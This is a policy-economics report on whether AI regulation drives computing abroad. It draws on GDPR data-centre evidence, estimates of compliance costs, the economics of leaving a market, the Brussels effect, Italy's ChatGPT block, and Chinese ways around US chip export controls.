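| Price at home (abroad = $1) | Elasticity of demand | Total hours after | Hours at home after | Hours abroad after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | 2 | 89 | 45 | 45 |
| $1.20 | 0.25 | 99 | 49 | 49 |
| $5.00 | 2 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

The second row uses the elasticity of demand for compute assumed in the previous section. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's equations always give an elasticity above 1, which is higher than the short-run evidence on AI suggests. When customers are less sensitive to price, the rule barely reduces total computing and shifts even more of it to the home country.

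Computing at home falls only in the third row. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only if home computing costs more than about four times as much as foreign computing. The cost gap for AI is probably smaller. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that putting AI data centres away from their users, where energy is easier to get, would cut construction costs by 44–47% and energy costs by 17–20%. If those figures are right, a data centre near its users costs nearly twice as much to build as a remote one.

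The model also includes a fixed cost of building a data centre at home. A large market can spread that cost over many customers, while a small country may end up with more expensive computing and no new data centre. The model predicts a larger increase where computing at home is cheaper. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found larger increases in countries that generate more electricity, which they use as a sign of cheaper computing. They also found larger increases in countries with better international connections, although the model makes no clear prediction about the effect of connections. Both groups of countries are mostly richer, which could explain either result.

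The model shows that the two studies are compatible, but it probably doesn't explain the decline that Demirer and colleagues measured. The EU firms in their main sample used only European data centres before the GDPR, so they had no foreign computing to move to Europe. They more likely cut back because the law's general duties made data more expensive. Any computing that did move to Europe must have come from other firms, such as the multinationals that the study left out.

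### What carries over to AI oversight

The evidence suggests that computing under the GDPR fell relative to the United States mainly because firms did less of it, rather than because they left. Storing less data is partly the aim of a privacy law. An AI safety rule that led firms to compute less would have a drawback if the work they gave up was harmless, but the reduction would not mean that dangerous work had moved abroad.

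AI regulation would probably also take time to have its full effect. The declines in storage and computation after the privacy law doubled between the first year and the second, so a study that stopped in May 2019 would have missed half the effect.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. AI regulation may also raise costs more for small firms, but a rule with a compute threshold would avoid much of this burden because it would exempt most small developers.

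The increase in data-centre openings is harder to apply to AI. A law that applies based on where a firm's customers are removes one reason to move computing abroad, but it doesn't by itself give firms a reason to bring computing home. The GDPR does give them a reason, because it also sets conditions on exporting data. A duty to test a model before selling it in Europe doesn't, since the test costs about the same whether the developer trained the model in Paris or Texas. To attract computing, a government would have to make foreign computing harder to use, for example by accepting safety tests only from data centres it can inspect.

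Even a rule about where data is stored may not determine where computing happens. India's central bank requires companies to store payment data only in India, but it lets them process the data abroad if they delete the foreign copies within 24 hours, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A similar rule for AI could require companies to store training data or finished models in one country but let them do the training in another.

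Training on text or code with little personal data may resemble cryptocurrency mining more than online retail. Privacy law had no measurable effect on where miners built, because it imposed no requirements on them. But conditions on exporting medical records could keep a training run that uses them in the country where the patients live.

These estimates can't be applied directly to AI regulation. Much of the GDPR's cost grows with each additional customer record, so firms can reduce it by storing less. Most of the cost of testing an AI model doesn't depend on how many people use it, so a developer saves little by computing slightly less and would have to cancel the model to avoid the cost entirely. The cloud records also mostly predate the generative AI boom and cover ordinary processors, not AI chips. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that advanced chips are concentrated in a few places and sometimes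 subject to export controls, so a country could gain data centres under a data-transfer law and still depend on foreign ones to train its most capable models.

The largest AI developers are more like the multinationals that Demirer and colleagues excluded than the domestic firms they studied. These developers already use data centres in several countries, and they can choose where to train their next model without changing where they sell. The finding that European firms mostly kept their computing where it was is therefore much better evidence about a bank or manufacturer that uses AI than about the companies that build the most capable models.

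## When does an AI company leave a market rather than comply?

To escape a destination-based rule lawfully, a developer has to give up its customers in the places that have the rule. It does better by staying if:

profit from the market + value of one product worldwide > cost of compliance

The profit is what the company would lose if it stopped selling there. The second term is what the compliant product adds to profits elsewhere. It is positive if customers in other countries prefer a tested model, or if other governments require the same tests. If the compliant version sells worse abroad, the term is negative, but the company can limit the loss to the cost of running both versions.

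### What compliance costs the largest developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The most detailed estimate of their cost, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), is based on a stricter draft from the European Parliament. It assumed that each model would need two rounds of outside testing and five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but it chose assumptions that should make the cost look high.

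| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total, as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | 0.07% |

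The cost of complying rises much more slowly than the size of the model. Documentation costs the same for every model, and The Future Society assumes that internal testing takes only a third longer when a model uses ten times as much compute.

The percentages are low partly because The Future Society counts the full price of the chips as an investment in one model, even though developers reuse the chips for others. If only a fifth of the hardware cost were assigned to GPT-4, the estimate for that model would rise from 0.22% to about 0.8%. The estimate also leaves out delay, legal risk and any changes the test results require.

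The American state laws probably cost less to comply with. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

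Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $500 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would cost $1.4 million. These figures show little more than the order of magnitude, because they are AI models' guesses and New York has since weakened the bill.

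Official estimates may be no better. The US government's figures for a proposed federal reporting rule on advanced AI imply a burden of 333 hours per company, and three trade groups objected that the true burden would be much higher. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) also describes a government audit that found large overestimates and underestimates among such figures.

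There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 alone costs developers, but it covers the same developers as RAISE and imposes similar duties. A developer that released five large models a year might therefore spend roughly $10 million a year complying with all three laws.

A much higher figure dates from the debate over the first draft of the AI Act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) said that compliance could cost up to 17% of investment in "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring staff. Yew and colleagues (2025) still cited 17%, along with a cost of up to €400,000 per system. The two figures are equal only for a project of about €2.4 million. For a billion-dollar training run, 17% would be $170 million, far more than any of the estimates for general-purpose models.

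### What a developer would lose by leaving

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

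SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its AI supercomputers. That is about $1.7 million an hour, slightly more than The Future Society's estimate of the cost of testing and documenting its largest model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, somewhat below Anthropic's recent pace. Suppose it earns 10% of that in the EU and keeps 40% of its EU revenue after paying to run the models. Leaving the EU would then cost it $2.4 billion a year, so leaving would save money only if compliance cost more than 240 times the $10 million estimate.

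Both companies made operating losses in the third quarter, but those losses don't make leaving a market more attractive. Training a model costs the same if the developer gives up a market, so losing that market's revenue would increase its losses.

Delay would cost more than testing. A model released three months late might be worth 14% less than its rivals, according to the estimate in an earlier section. If that held for every model this developer sold in the EU, the developer would lose $840 million a year but still make $1.6 billion there. None of the three laws requires a regulator's approval before release, so any delay they cause is probably shorter than three months.

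Fines could change the decision. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaches of the general-purpose duties and up to 7% for prohibited uses. For this developer, the maximum fines would be $1.8 billion and $4.2 billion. It would stay if it thought it could comply for $10 million, but it might leave if it couldn't tell what compliance required and expected a heavy fine every other year.

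New York's RAISE Act fines are too small to matter much. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a first violation now costs a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. Anthropic earns $3 million in less than half an hour. A company that disliked the law could break it and pay the fines for far less than it would cost to leave New York.

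Smaller markets have less leverage. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the United Kingdom lacks the EU's power to shape markets. But on the same assumptions, even a country that provided 0.5% of the developer's revenue would be worth $120 million a year, 12 times the cost of compliance.

For a small company, leaving can make more sense than complying. A start-up that sells hiring software and makes €150,000 a year in the EU would need almost three years to recover a €400,000 compliance cost, even if it paid that cost only once. It might reasonably leave the EU market or never enter it.

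### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply EU rules to the products they sell everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies change products sold outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law.

Some researchers argue that the de facto Brussels effect requires demand and supply to be fairly inelastic both inside and outside the EU. If European customers buy much less once products cost more or do less, the EU market shrinks and companies have less reason to comply. The same happens if investors and developers respond by moving their money and staff to other markets.

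Outside the EU, a product that follows EU rules has to compete with products that don't. Suppose a company makes $5 billion a year in profit outside the EU and could maintain a separate version for those customers for $200 million a year. If it sold the EU version everywhere instead, it would raise its price outside the EU by 2% to cover the added cost of compliance. With an elasticity of demand of −0.5, it would lose 1% of its sales there and $50 million in profit, which is less than the cost of a separate version. With an elasticity of −5, it would lose $500 million, so it would keep two versions. Demand for the company's product is more elastic when rivals can expand more easily.

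Meeting a strict standard can also increase demand for an AI product, because customers who can't judge for themselves whether it is safe may buy more of it. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's product-safety mark as a sign of quality.

They expect smaller firms, and firms in more competitive markets, to respond more strongly to regulation. A firm with many close rivals can't raise its prices without losing customers. A large company already has compliance staff, and it may benefit if the rules keep new competitors out. This matches the earlier finding that European privacy law raised data costs most for small firms, although Siegmann and Anderljung say the evidence on whether that law stifled start-ups is weak and inconclusive.

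Keeping two versions of a product costs more the earlier in development they have to differ. Tesla complied with a European rule on driver assistance by updating its Autopilot software to limit it in Europe, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule on training data could force a developer to train a second model from scratch, which would be a strong reason to sell one version everywhere.

Most of Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions can't be tested yet. They expected the strongest effect among high-risk products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

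The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The model a developer tests for the EU is usually the same one it sells elsewhere, so customers outside the EU benefit at no extra cost. But developers had already begun testing for dangerous capabilities voluntarily, so the law did not cause all of this testing.

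Rules on individual features spread less easily, because a company can switch a feature off for European users. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect governments to keep separate rules in the areas they care about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate in some other areas.

California can have a similar effect on the rest of the United States. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson put the chance of a de facto effect at about 80% for rules on training data and for rules like the EU's, but only about 20% for rules triggered by training compute. The last estimate was low because Josephson doubted that the public wanted such rules and thought developers might sell a less-trained version of a model in California.

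California has since passed SB 53, which has a compute threshold, so the political doubt was misplaced. Developers also can't confine the law's main benefit to California, because anyone in the world can read a published safety plan. But SB 53 is a weak test of Josephson's forecast, which was about laws that require safety features in the model itself.

Governments have more clearly copied each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that many rules for advanced AI now include incident reporting, but cover different companies and models. METR, which tests AI models, shows that California's SB 53 and the EU code both cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. A developer that reports everything within 72 hours can use one procedure in both states,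 so the stricter deadline may become the standard in practice.

### Products that reached Europe late

No leading AI developer has left the EU because of its AI rules, but some have delayed launches there. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The table lists four prominent products that arrived late.

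| Product | First release | EU release | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

All four did arrive, although the first European version of Meta AI offered only text chat. Google and Meta had been dealing with questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed its delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI Act's general-purpose duties can't have delayed any of the four directly, because those duties began in August 2025, after all four had arrived.

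The wording of privacy law can't fully explain why Bard and Claude launched in the United Kingdom months before they reached the EU, because the UK kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The languages spoken in each market, the attitude of regulators and the companies' other priorities may all have mattered.

Some products have stayed out of the EU for longer. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in 2025, doesn't give people or companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly. Since anyone can copy the files, this restriction limits Meta's legal exposure more than it keeps the models out of Europe.

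A delay can make sense even when the market is profitable. A free assistant built into a phone or social network brings in little money in its first few months, while a mistake could expose the company's whole European business to a fine. The company gives up little profit by waiting, and it learns how regulators interpret the law. This may explain why companies delay free features but rarely withdraw services that European businesses pay for.

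### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The clearest case of an AI service disappearing from a European market was forced by a regulator. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. With a national market at stake, OpenAI chose to comply. It responded to the authority's concerns, and the service returned in late April.

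*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines what users lost when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. It tracks more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares changes in activity in Italy with those in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available. Among Italian users who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered.

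That result was fragile, because only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a typical day and the paper's broader measures of output showed no clear change.

The 50% fall isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of losing ChatGPT, because Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of over 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison. It found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, only a small fall in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's faulty answers.

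Four working days may be too few to see the full effect. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Programmers also took up fewer programming languages. In this study, ChatGPT raised productivity most for less experienced programmers, which contradicts the 2024 paper.

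Bonabi and colleagues' longer period suits programming better, since a piece of work can take weeks, but it also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results. The loss was probably between zero and a few per cent.

Some users got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that people in Italy searched more for tools that hide where an internet connection comes from, and used one such tool more. Other AI coding assistants, including GitHub's, remained available. If a company withdraws from a country today, some of its customers will probably keep using its products through such tools, and others will switch to competitors.

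In April 2023, ChatGPT was four months old. Businesses have since built AI models into their own products, so losing a major supplier would be more disruptive now. That gives developers more bargaining power than OpenAI had in Italy, but they would also lose more revenue by leaving.

### When a threat to leave is credible

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave.

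Anthropic has expanded in Europe since the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began. Malay Mail (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company planned to hire more than 100 people in Dublin, London and Zurich, although only Dublin is in the EU. Anthropic has since opened an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe. This expansion is evidence that Anthropic wants European customers, but European rules could still affect development, because companies can open sales offices while training their models elsewhere.

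Lancieri and colleagues describe a further step in the game between governments and companies, in which companies can respond to stepped-up enforcement by withdrawing from the market. One of their examples is Google, which left mainland China over censorship.

We can judge whether a threat to leave is credible by starting from the last step, when the developer chooses whether to leave or comply. The developer in the earlier example would lose $2.4 billion a year by leaving the EU and save about $10 million, so a government that knew these numbers would ignore its threat.

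Governments don't know whether a company will leave, and even an unlikely departure can worry them. Suppose a government gains 1 unit from a rule if the company stays but loses 9 if it leaves. The government should drop the rule if it thinks the chance of departure is more than 10%. A company can therefore influence the law even if the government thinks it will probably stay.

Companies may also threaten to move their development while continuing to sell in the market. OpenAI told California legislators in 2024 that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But the bill would have covered developers that did business in California, wherever they were based, so they couldn't have escaped it just by moving their head offices.

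Where a company trains its models matters more under copyright law. When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario, OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction, partly because the company had trained its models outside Canada. In 2025, the court allowed the case to proceed.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the broader claim that a country falls behind if it regulates AI. It argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for deregulation to give a country a lasting lead, and cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty.

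The first argument is reasonable, but it is about countries' technological leads. California could still lose jobs and tax revenue if a company moved to Texas, even if both states had equally good AI a few months later. The second argument relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but we can't infer from it how AI developers would respond to a costly safety rule.

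### Have threats changed the law?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay looks at first like a success for companies that threatened to leave.

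But the delay mostly helps companies that make or use high-risk products such as hiring software. The general-purpose duties, which matter more to OpenAI and Meta, stayed in force. If threats from the largest developers had been the main cause, the EU would probably have relaxed those duties first.

The delay has several other possible explanations. SoftwareSeni, a software company, links it to technical standards that weren't ready, which would have left companies unsure how to comply. Teichmann places the package in a wider debate about European competitiveness that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy. The United States was also pressing its allies to regulate AI less. Concern about competitiveness includes a fear that companies will invest elsewhere, so the possibility of exit may have contributed to the delay even if no particular threat did.

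Companies can also lobby without threatening to leave, and they don't always succeed. During negotiations over the AI Act, Google (2023) argued that any extra tier of rules should depend on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. The final Act allows regulators to consider capabilities, but still presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

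California provides better evidence that threats matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after strong industry opposition, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The law firm ZwillGen lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully, and penalties based on the cost of compute. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers, while SB 53 covers only developers.

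The threat of companies leaving probably contributed to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but we can't tell how much. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he also objected that the bill regulated models by size without considering how people used them, and he then commissioned an expert report that shaped SB 53. Opponents had raised many other concerns, including the bill's effect on open-weight models.

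New York cut the maximum penalties in its RAISE Act by 90% and replaced the act's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, even though AI companies could hardly leave the market. The act covers models that developers deploy or operate in the state, so a company could escape it only by giving up customers in one of the world's main financial centres.

New York's RAISE Act was weaker than the version legislators had first passed, and one likely reason was pressure from Washington. In December 2025, shortly before New York enacted the law, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Another likely reason was the example of California's SB 53, which Bloomberg Government's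 *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* had suggested could shape legislation nationwide.

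## What have chip export controls shown about avoidance?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted which companies can buy its most advanced AI chips, and Chinese developers have looked for other ways to get computing power. The controls have a different purpose from an oversight rule, but they have the longest record of avoidance of any rule on AI compute. They show how one group of buyers with urgent demand has responded to a very high regulatory cost.

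### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the main controls in October 2022. Sellers need a licence to export chips above a certain performance level to China. A "foreign direct product rule" extends this requirement to goods made abroad with American technology, because nearly all of these chips are made in Taiwan and a rule covering only shipments from the US would miss most of them. BIS broadened such rules in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

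The controls then became looser in some ways and tighter in others. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explains that the change made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25% of sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

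On 19 November 2026, BIS tightened the controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule makes four main changes:

- Sellers need a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
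- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer without approved or authorised status falls outside the controls on data-centre chips.
- The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

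"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of how much computing a set of chips can do. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

### Renting compute abroad

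Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country without breaking American law. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Much of this computing took place in Southeast Asia, including Johor. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

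Nobody has a precise figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the about 20 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) that chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. It estimates that about 9 million of them are available for anyone to rent. That is a very loose upper limit on what Chinese companies rent, since customers from the rest of the world use the same pool. But even a tenth of it would be 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of all the compute inside China.

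The early effects of the November rule suggest the rental business was large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites the firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers put thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips on the market.

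Rental prices have moved as the earlier formulas predict for a rule that restricts one group of buyers when supply is nearly fixed. A Taiwanese news report, 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), says that the rent for a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% after mid-November. In the United States, it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Cheaper chips for everyone else would count as leakage under a rule meant to reduce total computing, but they are not a problem for export controls that aim only to keep the chips from Chinese companies. The American decline may have had other causes, since 方 attributes it to relatively plentiful supply.

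### How many chips sellers have diverted

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to give a median of 530,000. Its largest source of uncertainty is the detection rate. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators or journalists have found a quarter of the diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China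 by the volume each one probably handles, and gives 700,000.

Other estimates are similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its second estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates.

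Nanos and colleagues give a higher figure: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is enough power for a little over a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips do more computing with the same power. The figure is from December 2026, so it probably includes most of another year of shipments. It also relies partly on private data. Public trade statistics provide some support, but their customs category includes ordinary servers as well as AI ones.

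Enforcement has mostly come after the chips moved. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware. They allege that $510 million of it reached China. Selling the chips is legal within China, so American authorities can act only against people and companies they can reach.

### What the price premium measures

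The difference between Chinese and American prices shows what avoidance costs the buyer. If the controls had no effect, a server would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in California, plus shipping. A lasting premium means the controls are limiting supply, even though some chips get through, because buyers would otherwise import more chips until the gap closed. Economists use the same reasoning to express an import quota as the tariff that would raise prices by the same amount.

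In the 2024 and 2025 cases that Epoch AI describes, diverted chips typically sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Premiums in 2026 have been much larger. The table shows reported prices for an eight-chip B300 server.

| Date in 2026 | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $1.1 million | about 2.75 | 快科技 |
| Early November | $2.8 million | not given | Downing |
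| Late November | up to $3.4 million | 5–6 | Ferreira |
| Early December | $3.0 million | not given | 方 |

The June figure comes from *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (快科技, 2026), which attributes the premium to American action against illegal imports. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported the $2.8 million price ten days before the new rule took effect, so the rule can't explain most of the increase since June. The $3.4 million figure comes from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). These are mainly asking prices, and resellers told the *South China Morning Post* that they had run out of B300 servers, so few buyers may have paid $3 million.

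Older chips also became more expensive, since some buyers settle for worse chips when the best ones are scarce. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

To compare the premium with the cost of an oversight rule, we can convert it into an hourly cost. If the $3.4 million server costs 5.5 times the American price, the American price is about $620,000. If its eight chips run constantly for four years, they provide about 280,000 chip-hours, so the hardware costs $2.21 per chip-hour in the United States and $12.13 in China. If electricity, the building and staff add $1 per chip-hour in both places, the total is $3.21 in the United States and $13.13 in China, an increase of about 310%. The testing duty in the first section cost the developer 3%, or about a hundredth as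 much.

The same calculation for the June price gives about $4.90 per chip-hour. The American rent in October, $7.72, was above that but far below the late November figure. If rents abroad were similar, stricter enforcement made renting look much better than buying a diverted server, shortly before the United States restricted renting too. The comparison is rough because few owners keep their chips busy all the time. Diverted servers also come without Nvidia's support, which raises their real cost above the price.

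We can't infer from the premium how many chips get through. A price five times the American one could mean that very few chips arrive, or that many arrive but demand is very strong. The buyers who pay it are also the ones who want the chips most, and others may have given up at a much lower price.

### Domestic chips and more efficient methods

Chinese companies have also replaced American chips with Chinese ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Chinese manufacturers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. According to Reuters, as cited by 方, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun shifting their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips.

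These market shares probably overstate the growth of Chinese production. Suppose Nvidia had sold 95 servers and Chinese companies 5, and the controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 7. The Chinese share would rise to 42% even if Chinese companies sold no more servers than before. Chinese chip production has grown, but Huawei still makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia.

Chinese chips are also imperfect substitutes for Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that the software for Chinese chips is less stable and poorly documented, and that controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. When Western chips are hard to get, developers can still train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

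A developer can also use less compute for the same result. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all released strong models despite the controls, but we can't tell how much they owe to more efficient methods without knowing how much compute they used. American officials say that Moonshot used restricted chips abroad, and *The Information* reported that DeepSeek built a model with thousands of smuggled chips, though Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched". The US government has also accused Chinese developers of training their systems to imitate American models.

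### How the rules followed the avoidance

BIS has repeatedly extended the controls to cover responses that earlier versions allowed. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below the performance limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s from 2024 until BIS began to require a licence in April 2025. These imports provided computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s, or a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for diversion. AI developers might similarly design models to fall just below a compute threshold.

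Companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go. When the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, some exporters were unsure whether this older requirement still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that it did.

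Closing the rental route took longer. Egan and Heim had proposed identity checks for large cloud customers in 2023. In January 2026, BIS required H200 buyers in China to screen for unauthorised remote users, but this requirement did not address data centres elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was mapping legal rentals abroad by August, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Early in November, Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. Two weeks later, more than four years after the first controls, BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

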